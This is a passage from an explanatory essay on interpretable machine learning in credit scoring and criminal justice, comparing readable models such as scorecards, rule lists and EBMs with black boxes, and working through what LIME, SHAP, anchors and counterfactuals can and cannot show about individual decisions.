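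Entrants had to predict who would fall behind, and explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who was on the team that built the readable model, later wrote that the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards. But the team's own entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says the guidelines asked for explanations, though not necessarily for a readable model.

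The Duke team decided against a black box because each of the 23 features was meaningful to people. With data like that, they expected most methods, including readable ones, to perform about equally well. They were less sure that FICO would welcome the result, since a company that sells scores may prefer a model it can keep secret. They thought their work might have helped FICO's customers more than it helped FICO.

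### How the Duke model scores an applicant

The team sorted the features into ten groups of one to four, such as late payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. Each group has its own small scorecard, which estimates the risk of default from those features alone. A final scorecard then combines the ten estimates:

risk from group k = σ(b_k + points for each feature in the group)

final risk = σ(b + α₁ × risk from group 1 + ... + α₁₀ × risk from group 10)

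The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The program learns the constants, the points and the weights α from past cases, and no weight can be negative.

One group contains a single feature, an external risk estimate, which is a summary rating where higher means safer. These are its points, with the risk of default that each band implies on this feature alone:

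| Rating | Points towards default | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 | 82% |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 | 67% |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 | 49% |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |

The team gives a risk of 81.9% for an applicant rated below 64. For 1.799 points to produce that risk, the group's constant must be about −0.29, which also gives the other risks in the table.

The program builds the table in steps. Everyone who has a rating starts at −1.094, and the program adds 0.768 if the rating is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. It can't make any of these additions negative, so a worse rating never lowers the estimated risk. Lenders also impose this monotonic constraint on neural networks.

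The team published one worked case, "Demo 1", with a 95.2% risk of default. To find the main reasons, they multiplied each group's risk by its weight. Late payments came first with 1.973 and the age of accounts second with 1.947. They then took the two largest items within each of these groups:

- a code of 6 or less for the most serious late payment in the past 12 months
- 95% or fewer of accounts never paid late
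- an average account age of 48 months or less
- an average account age of 69 months or less

The last item is redundant because anyone below 48 months is also below 69. A lender would have to merge the two before writing to the applicant. But the items are terms in the model's calculation, so nobody needs a second method to guess at them.

The external risk estimate is a weak point because it is itself a consolidated score that someone else calculated. An inherently interpretable model is only as understandable as its inputs, so a deployer that wants to explain decisions also has to check where the inputs come from.

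### The scores

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), Chen, Lin and colleagues compared the model with a range of others. They split the data into ten parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were right. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

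| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| The same approach with one layer | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, a sum of many small decision trees | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The readable model's lead of 0.6 points over XGBoost means little, because results varied by about 2 points between the ten tests. The main finding is that the readable model was no less accurate. The team also improved the accuracy of the black boxes in the table by giving them the banded features it had prepared for its own model. On the original features, XGBoost scored 70.9% and the neural network 68.4%. Preparing the data well made more difference to accuracy than choosing a complicated model.

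The designers of one of the models ran this comparison, and they might have tuned their own model more carefully. But FICO's own researchers came to a similar view. One of them wrote in a company post that a credit-scoring model can predict very well without being a black box. When FICO tried machine learning on credit scores, it found that the biggest benefit was building predictive models quickly, and that the models became more opaque as a result (FICO). This conclusion suits FICO, which sells scores that its experts help to design, but the company also has far more credit data than most researchers.

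Teams from IBM, Duke and New York University won prizes, with IBM taking first. The score that decided the winner measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to read (FICO). *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* (Rudin) describes IBM's model as six questions with an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62.

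The winning model was apparently readable too, but it would make about 200 more mistakes than Duke's for every 10,000 applicants. It was also much worse at ranking people by risk, partly because a yes-or-no rule doesn't show which of two refused applicants came closer to approval. A bank that charges riskier borrowers more interest needs that ranking. On these data, the trade-off was between a very short readable model and a longer readable one.

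### COMPAS and two short formulas

American judges and parole boards use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A private company calculates it from more than 130 items and keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
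2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested a model with even simpler inputs on records from the same county. It was a weighted sum of age and number of previous convictions, and it was right 66.8% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time.

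COMPAS is an odd test of whether readable models match black boxes, though people often cite these results as proof that they do. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate. Another of Dressel and Farid's results is better evidence about complexity. They gave seven features to a support vector machine, a method that can fit complicated patterns, and it was right 65.2% of the time. Each of these models was wrong about roughly one person in three, perhaps because the records don't contain much information about who will be arrested.

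A short model is less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that test scores don't reflect. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error. For the rule list, which needs only age, sex and prior offences, the figure is about 3%, and the defendant can check all three entries. Rudin cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

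The rule list's faults are also easy to see. Its first rule treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Many people would object to that, and a court able to read the list could order the rule removed.

### The main kinds of readable model

In a rule list like the one above, the first rule that fits decides the case. A decision tree splits cases into branches instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) shows a small tree for the same task. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest if they are 26 or over, and if they are younger, the prediction also depends on their prior crimes and juvenile record. The whole explanation for a 30-year-old with two prior crimes is that they have three or fewer priors and are 26 or over.

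Trees and lists are only readable if they are sparse, meaning that they have few branches or rules. Developers can build this into the training by choosing the model that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older programs choose one split at a time and never reconsider it, so they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS finds the best possible list under this formula. It took less than a minute on the Broward County data because its designers proved theorems that let it skip most candidate lists.

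Additive models suit features that are numbers, such as income or months of credit history. They take the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + f_k(x_k)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability p of default. The function g converts it to another scale, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each f is a curve that gives the points for one feature, and b is a constant. A scorecard is an additive model in which each curve is a series of flat steps.

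An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns a curve for each feature from very small decision trees. The program goes through the features in turn, thousands of times, and adjusts each curve slightly on each pass. It then adds together each feature's trees to produce a single readable graph. An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of features, which developers display as coloured grids.

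Here is how a bank could read one prediction from such a model, with invented figures:

| Term | Applicant's details | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.2 |
| Missed payments | 2 in the past year | +0.9 |
| Credit use | 85% of card limits | +0.7 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | +0.3 |
| Monthly income | €2,600 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments and credit use together | 2 and 85% | +0.2 |
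| Total | | +0.5 |

Log odds of 0.5 correspond to a 62% risk of default. If the applicant paid down their cards, so that the credit-use term became −0.3 and the pair term became zero, the total would be −0.7 and the risk 33%. The bank can use the same table to give the reasons and the effect of the change, as long as it accounts for credit use appearing in two rows.

The table accurately describes the model, but it doesn't measure how much each fact matters in the world. If the model also included debts sent to collectors, which often follow missed payments, training could divide the points between the two features in several ways with almost no change in the predictions.

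### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Rudin argues that the trade-off between readability and accuracy is a myth for tables of meaningful features. After careful preparation of such data, simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well. Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the models let the team find errors in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

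She also offers a reason why accurate readable models might be common. Any set of records is finite, so it can't single out one best model. Many different models will fit it almost equally well, and researchers call them the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For some small allowance ε, the set is

all models whose error ≤ the best model's error + ε

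If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. Nobody can list all its members, but similar scores from very different algorithms are a sign that it is large. On the FICO data, XGBoost, a neural network and ordinary logistic regression all scored within a point of one another.

Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof. A large set of models could still contain none that a person can follow, and if one does exist, finding it may take a lot of computation.

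Some applicants whom a bank refuses under one model in the Rashomon set would pass under another that is just as accurate. Two models that are each right about 74% of applicants could disagree about as many as 52% of them if they never made the same mistake, though real models share many mistakes and disagree far less often. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a refusal won't show that an equally accurate model would have accepted the applicant. Because the choice of model is one of the reasons for such a refusal, the bank should keep a record of the alternatives it considered.

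### Where the black box earns its place

Rudin's argument depends on features that are meaningful by themselves, and a single pixel isn't. Rudin and Carlson accept that deep neural networks lead in computer vision. Text raises a similar difficulty because a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of the pictures it trained on. It might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes researchers adapted to make them. They show which parts they treated as similar, but nobody can read how they measure similarity.

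Some tables are also hard for simple models, because the effect of one feature depends on several others. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, measured performance with the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
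| Hand gestures from motion data | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Forest type from maps of terrain and soil | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the credit data, a weighted sum is nearly as accurate as XGBoost. It does far worse on the forest data, where the same soil might, for example, favour one kind of tree in a valley and another on a mountain. The decision tree does much better there, but one that fits more than 580,000 records may well have too many branches for anyone to read as a whole.

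Elhadri and colleagues narrowed the gap with a neural network whose internal signals they separated and described with short rules. It scored 0.634 on the gestures and 0.878 on the forests. But the researchers acknowledge that they write the rules after training and can't always find one for a signal. A single forest prediction also uses 115 signals on average, so a list of their rules, with some missing, would not explain much to the person who received it.

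Readable models can also take more work. Someone has to decide what "readable" means for the task and prepare features that people understand, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Rudin thinks the effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes decision, which is probably true for society but not always for the company that pays the analysts.

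In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London raised a more fundamental objection, writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and used lithium for mood disorders without knowing its mechanism. Other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful when researchers tested them. London concludes that hospitals should demand careful proof that a system is accurate for a specific use, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could hurt patients. Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, call judging a system by its results "outcome reasoning", and say it is the main way people decide whether a black box performs well.

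This argument is good when someone can observe the results. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, whatever the system predicted. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it can't measure the mistake that a refused applicant complains about. FICO's data had the same gap because they covered only people who had opened an account.

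A model can also test well for the wrong reason. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the condition of the lungs. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital and badly at another.

And London's argument is about whether to adopt a system, so it doesn't help someone show that the system has made a mistake about them. If a bank counts a stranger's default against an applicant, its excellent record with everyone else doesn't address that applicant's complaint. The ICO's citizens' juries made a similar distinction between medical decisions and job shortlisting.

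### What larger tests have found since

One competition and one county's records are a narrow basis for a general claim, and researchers have since run much larger comparisons. Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven additive models against seven widely used machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call that study strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though limited to one family of readable models.

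Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with one another, so their results can't show how readable models compare in accuracy with other models, but they can help someone choose among readable ones. For predicting a number, EBMs and a method that searches for a suitable formula did best, and plain weighted sums did worst. For yes-or-no predictions, as in most lending and hiring, EBMs did slightly better than the rest, but the scores overlapped heavily. The researchers couldn't predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best, so a deployer has to try several. Some methods train slowly, especially those that search for the smallest possible model.

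The strongest challenge to readable models on tables now comes from tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, the network predicts the rest without further training. In October 2026, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum compared one of these networks, TabICLv2, with many other models in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026). They also tested their own partly readable model, TICL³. CatBoost, in the table below, is another black box made of many decision trees.

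| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Averaged over all 386 evaluations, the EBM was about 1.1 points less accurate than CatBoost and 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2. Logistic regression trailed TabICLv2 by about 8.5 points. So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018 but less well against the newest ones. The tests used at most 1,600 training records from each dataset. A large bank has far more, so the gaps there could be different.

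The EBM fell further behind when predicting a number. Its typical error was 0.601, compared with 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.479 for TabICLv2. Idaho's budget tool made this kind of prediction when it estimated what a person's care would cost.

TICL³ tries to keep most of the foundation model's accuracy in a form that people can read. It first fits one weighted sum to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new applicant, it then finds the 400 past cases that the foundation model represents as most similar, and fits a second weighted sum to the errors that remain among them. Adding the two gives a set of weights for this applicant, and each feature's contribution is

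contribution = (applicant's value − average value) × weight

The contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the applicant's score. TICL³ was only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations.

But only the last step of TICL³ is inherently interpretable. The contributions don't show why the foundation model chose those 400 cases, or how each feature influenced the weights. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that age contributed nothing to their score, even though age helped determine which people the model compared them with. A small change in the applicant's details can also bring in different cases and abruptly change the explanation.

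*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a model with the same limitation. It predicts a weighted average of past outcomes, so if it gives equal weight to the 20 most similar borrowers and 13 of them defaulted, the predicted risk is 65%. On 55 datasets it performed as well as existing foundation models, though in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests the 20-neighbour version trailed the newer TabICLv2 by 0.8 to 4.7 points. The applicant could ask who the 20 borrowers were, but the bank may have to keep their records confidential, and it couldn't explain why the network rated them as similar.

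### Checking the claim before buying

A vendor's claim that a readable model would be less accurate is most doubtful when the data are a table of familiar facts about people and the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as loan default or re-arrest. The claim is more believable when the model uses images, free text or sensor data, when features interact strongly, or when the output is an amount. Even then, the loss depends on the data and on which readable model the vendor tried, and logistic regression may lose eight points where an EBM loses three.

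Rudin suggests that the law could forbid a black box in some high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A deployer can already put that requirement into a contract. The vendor would have to train a sparse tree, an EBM and its own model on the same records, with equally careful preparation, and test all three on cases not used in training.

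The deployer can then work out how many people the difference affects. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a drop in accuracy of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. But these tests assume that the information about each applicant is correct, and in practice some of it is not. If applicants who can read the reasons for their refusals find more than 1,000 mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and the lender corrects them, the readable model will make fewer wrong decisions overall.

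## LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals: what an explanation added afterwards can show

Some deployers will still choose a black box, because their data are images or text or because the best readable model makes noticeably more mistakes. They then need a post-hoc method to explain individual decisions. A model small enough to check by hand shows how the common methods work and how differently they can describe the same refusal.

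Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has both a missed payment (A) and a new job (B), and accepts everyone else. Of all applicants, 10% have a missed payment and 50% have a new job. The two are independent, so 5% have both. One of these refused applicants asks why. A short and complete answer would be that the applicant had both a missed payment and a new job, and that the bank would have lent the money if either had been absent.

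### Four explanations of the same refusal

LIME fits its weighted sum to altered copies of the applicant, which it draws from a surrounding area. It looks for the weights that minimise

average of (weighted sum − model's output)²

A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0. If LIME draws all four combinations of A and B equally often, the best fit is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B, which gives the two facts equal weight. The sum for this applicant is 0.75 instead of 1, because no weighted sum can reproduce a rule that requires both facts. If LIME draws copies at the rates found among all applicants, the weights become 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the new job. Both calculations are correct. Whoever sets up LIME has to choose how to draw the copies, and that choice determines whether the new job looks as important as the missed payment or only a fifth as important.

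SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Let v(J) be the model's average output when the features in a group J have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The share of feature j is

Φ_j = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

where |J| is the number of features in the group, d is the total number of features, and the sum covers every group J that leaves out j. In other words, the method adds the applicant's facts one at a time, notes how much each one changes the average output, and averages the changes over every possible order. The bank's rule gives these averages:

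| Facts added so far | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 |
| New job | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 |

The missed payment raises the average output by 0.45 if it is added first and by 0.9 if it is added second, so its share is the mean of the two, 0.675. The new job adds 0.05 if it is first and 0.5 if it is second, so its share is 0.275. The two shares add up to 0.95, the gap between this applicant's output and the average.

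SHAP therefore gives the missed payment about two and a half times as large a share as the new job, although removing either one reverses the refusal. The missed payment gets more because it is rarer, so adding it changes the average more. If 50% of applicants had a missed payment and 10% had a new job, the two shares would swap exactly, even though the rule, applicant and refusal were the same. As with American credit notices, the ranking depends on which other applicants the lender uses for comparison. An applicant told that the missed payment was the main reason may wait years for it to drop off their record, when a few more months in the job would have been enough.

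The number of groups in the formula doubles with each extra feature. With the 23 features in FICO's competition, each share requires about 4.2 million groups, so programs often estimate the result from a sample.

An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant and usually gives the people it covers the same decision as the applicant. Its precision is the proportion of people under the rule who get that decision, and its coverage is the proportion of all people who fall under it. Extending the rule "has a missed payment" to "has a missed payment and a new job" reduces coverage from 10% to 5% but raises precision from 50% to 100%. In this case, the longer rule is the bank's own. In a model with hundreds of features, a rule short enough to read will usually have exceptions.

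A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change v to the applicant's details x that alters the decision:

minimise the size of v, subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

Here two changes tie for smallest, so which one the program reports depends on how it measures the size of a change. If the program reports only the missed payment, the applicant cannot tell that the new job mattered too. Many programs also search by trial and error, so the small change they find may not be the smallest.

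### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Anyone can check these explanations against the bank's rule, but someone given explanations of a real black box has no rule to check them against, so they can't tell which of two conflicting explanations to believe. Such conflicts are common. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which different methods tended to give widely different results and a single method's results changed with its settings. An organisation can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

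*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that the simple models behind many explanations tend to be least accurate near the decision threshold. Applicants who narrowly miss a loan are close to that threshold, and they have the most reason to ask which detail made the difference.

Some methods also give the same person different explanations on different runs, because they use random sampling or random starting points. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on this and other properties. Its researchers started with ratings from ChatGPT, checked them against the literature and changed every one. They then compared the ratings with their reading of Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers how a deployer explains a decision to the person affected. On that reading, the explanation must be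 short and stable, and must name the features that mattered and no others. It should also have some resistance to manipulation.

| Method | Names only what mattered | Misses nothing that mattered | Stable | Resists manipulation | Short | Fit with Article 86 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
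| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The last column averages faithfulness, robustness and brevity, with resistance to manipulation at half weight. Anchors come second even though the researchers treat stability as mandatory and gave anchors the lowest possible rating for it. In the average, a high score for brevity can offset a low one for stability. A court might not accept that trade-off, because someone who asks twice and gets two different reasons will doubt both.

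SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness also need careful interpretation. In the bank example, 0.675 and 0.275 are the correct values under the formula, and the explanation includes both relevant facts and no others. An applicant could still read these values without realising that changing either fact alone would have reversed the decision. The researchers warn that their scores only compare the methods with one another and don't prove that any of them complies with the law.

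### A proof about complex models

Better software could reduce the variation between runs, but Günther and colleagues proved that some of the weakness would remain even if every method gave exact, repeatable results. Their theorem comes closer to what an applicant asks for than Suzuki and Wang's does, because it concerns explanations of single decisions rather than of a whole system.

The proof starts from what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is some kind of decision tree. Once the bank refuses, the recipient can discard every tree that would have accepted them. Günther and colleagues call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation then lets the recipient discard every tree that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of results for other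 people. For a random sample S of a given size, the condition is

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

The notation |S means that only the outputs for the people in S count, and ⊊ means that the left-hand set is strictly smaller.

The bank could accept or refuse each of five other applicants, which makes 32 possible patterns of decisions. If all 32 are still possible after the explanation, the recipient has learned nothing certain about how the model treats those five. An explanation is uninformative when the same is true of practically every sample of applicants, whatever its size.

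The common methods all fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex:

- A gradient explanation gives the slope of the score at the applicant's own details. A flexible enough model can have any slope at that point and then turn in another direction immediately beyond it. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of this method, though LIME samples a wider area, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover every version of it.
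- SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put everyone else in the sample in tiny compartments of their own and treat them in any way at all, without changing the applicant's SHAP values.
- An anchor with a precision of 95% leaves room for exceptions, and any particular person who satisfies the rule could be one of them.
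- An ordinary counterfactual establishes the result at a single point. An applicant may learn that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, but a complex model could accept £45,000 and refuse £45,100.

The result holds for any finite number of explanations, so a hundred refused applicants who pooled their SHAP values would be no better off. It holds even if the organisation is honest, calculates everything exactly and presents it clearly.

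The same methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple or smooth. A decision tree of depth K has at most 2^K end points, so a tree three questions deep has at most eight and can't treat each person in a large sample separately. An explanation of one decision therefore narrows down how the tree could decide other cases. For a smooth model, suppose the bank guarantees that an extra £1,000 of income never changes the score by more than 0.01, and tells an applicant that they would pass by 0.05 with an income of £45,000. The applicant can then be sure of passing at any income between £40,000 and £50,000 if nothing else changes.

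Even the misleading SHAP values in the bank example are informative in this sense. Suppose the applicant knows that the model uses only two yes-or-no facts and how common each is. The SHAP values add up to 0.95, so the bank refuses 5% of people. Both facts are true of exactly 5% of people, including this applicant, whom the bank refused. The bank must therefore accept everyone else. A statistician could work out the whole rule this way, but few applicants would.

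Two kinds of explanation are informative even for complex models. A perfect anchor, which is a rule without exceptions, guarantees the same decision for everyone it covers. The closest counterfactual guarantees that anyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant, but the programs used in practice rarely guarantee that they have found the closest one.

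SHAP can be uninformative even when a model has a readable structure. In an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve, SHAP correctly reports how far the applicant's value moves the score from its average. But if the curves can jump without limit, this is still uninformative, because a curve's height at one value doesn't determine its height at any other. A bank with such a model can simply show the applicant the whole curve.

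This is a genuine impossibility result. If recipients know only that a model belongs to a very broad class, no finite number of SHAP values, gradients, imperfect anchors or ordinary counterfactuals will let them conclude with certainty how it treats a random group of other people. The bank may know much more about its model and can tell recipients some of it.

Despite this result, a counterfactual of the kind the EU court suggested in CK's case is still true if the bank has confirmed it by rerunning the model. The proof doesn't rule out conclusions that are merely probable, a question Günther and colleagues leave for later research. It covers tables of data but not text or images.

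Passing the test doesn't guarantee much either. A decision tree 20 questions deep counts as simple in this theory, but it can have more than a million end points, and an explanation might rule out almost nothing about it. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary but by no means sufficient condition for a good explanation.

### Getting a decision overturned

A counterfactual can show an applicant seeking recourse what to aim for, but an applicant contesting the decision has to show that it was wrong when the bank made it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals can at most show that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's.

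Their example uses 1,000 German credit records and a decision tree grown to 16 levels. The tree refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more improved this person's chances. That looks absurd, but it wouldn't settle an appeal, because the mistake could be the acceptance at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

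They construct a small case in which this happens. Each applicant has one feature, x, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to lend to anyone above 50%. Its faulty model doubles x when x is below 0.5. The model estimates a 40% chance for an applicant with x = 0.2, so the bank correctly refuses the loan. It estimates 52% for a very similar applicant with x = 0.26, so the bank wrongly approves the loan. The refused applicant's counterfactual therefore reveals a real error, but the error is in someone else's favour.

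The German tree was right 68% of the time, compared with about 70% for a bank that accepted everyone and 73% for a tree of only three levels. A competent lender would not use it, and a monotonic constraint on the loan amount would have prevented the absurd result. But the logical point doesn't depend on this tree, because accurate models also make mistakes on cases similar to those of some people they judge correctly.

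Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should persuade a decision-maker to change its mind.

The most unusual is conflicting predictions from equally good models, the Rashomon set again. The bank trains many models by the same procedure and counts how many would accept the applicant. If p is the proportion that accept, then

chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant ≥ the smaller of p and 1 − p

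Suppose 40 models out of 100 accept and 60 refuse. If acceptance is correct given the information the bank has, 60 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are wrong, so the chance of a mistake is at least 40%. A close split is a good reason for a person to look at the case, but it seems too weak to overturn the refusal on its own, since the bank has to decide somehow and most of its models refuse.

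Applicants have a stronger case when the bank's data about them are wrong. To make it, they need to see the details the bank used and test corrected ones on the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. If the missed payment in the bank example was a stranger's, running the model again without it reverses the decision. The bank can hardly object to that result without doubting its own model.

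The last kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information does not make an ideal decision-maker err more often on average. Real organisations don't have a model that can process every document a person might send, so someone has to judge how much the new fact matters. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that people should always be able to submit such evidence, especially when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about them.

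They argue that European law may already give people rights to all three. The GDPR lets people express their point of view, which could include new facts, and requires organisations to correct inaccurate data. The right to know how equally good models would have decided is the most speculative. They acknowledge that training many models, offering what-if access and reading everyone's documents would cost money, and that access could reveal proprietary information. They answer that an organisation unable to support appeals should perhaps not automate the decision.

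Huang and Grote also conclude that counterfactuals are not enough for contesting a decision. They are more optimistic than Freiesleben and colleagues because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review. They also consider discrimination, as in the case of the job applicant Kenji, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside.

Finding a counterfactual that reveals discrimination can take many attempts. A model might still reject an applicant if they were white, or if they were a man, but accept them if they were a white man. With five features that the employer must not use, there are 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own what-if questions instead of receiving whichever counterfactual the organisation selects. They would limit the number of questions, since someone with unlimited access could reconstruct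 the model or infer other people's data. They would also provide case workers to help people use their questions well.

They describe a hospital system that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan, and would not have if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. His diagnosis is the sort of overlooked fact that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind, and the counterfactual about his diet shows him why it matters. So a counterfactual can lead someone to evidence that overturns a decision, even if it could never overturn the decision by itself. Yaojun had to know a good deal of medicine to make the connection, which is why Huang and Grote want case workers.

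Both papers treat recourse as the easier use of counterfactuals, but the proof by Günther and colleagues applies there too. An applicant who follows the advice and comes back a year later will be older, with a different balance and a longer credit history. The bank tested only the one change, so a complex model might refuse them again. Someone who corrects an error in the original data avoids this problem, because the bank reruns the same model on the exact corrected details. A bank that gives advice about the future should therefore either promise to honour it for a stated period or test that small changes in the other details don't alter the result.

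### Debugging, audit and models with no readable substitute

These methods are better suited to helping developers find faults. The strange effect of the loan amount in the German tree would be an excellent reason for the bank to repair the tree, even though it couldn't prove that a particular refusal was wrong. A false lead does developers little harm, since they have the model and can run as many tests as they like. Afroogh and colleagues, who want researchers to abandon post-hoc explanations as a way of winning users' trust, accept that the methods help with debugging. Günther and colleagues also defend them for exploring data and finding faults in code.

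An auditor is in a similar position if the organisation gives them access to the model. SHAP values for thousands of applicants might suggest that postcode has a large effect in one city. The auditor can then look for evidence of this by changing postcodes directly and seeing which decisions change. An auditor who receives only the SHAP values has the same difficulty as an applicant.

When no readable model performs well enough, a deployer has to compare a post-hoc explanation with no explanation. Afroogh and colleagues call this a false choice. They would have experts verify a system's results and certify it, much as London proposed for medicine, but certification gives a refused person nothing to check. A counterfactual that the deployer has confirmed by rerunning the model gives that person at least one true statement about their own case. It is more useful with a list of the data used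 and a chance to ask further what-if questions, neither of which requires anyone to understand the model.

### Whether explanations help people or reassure them

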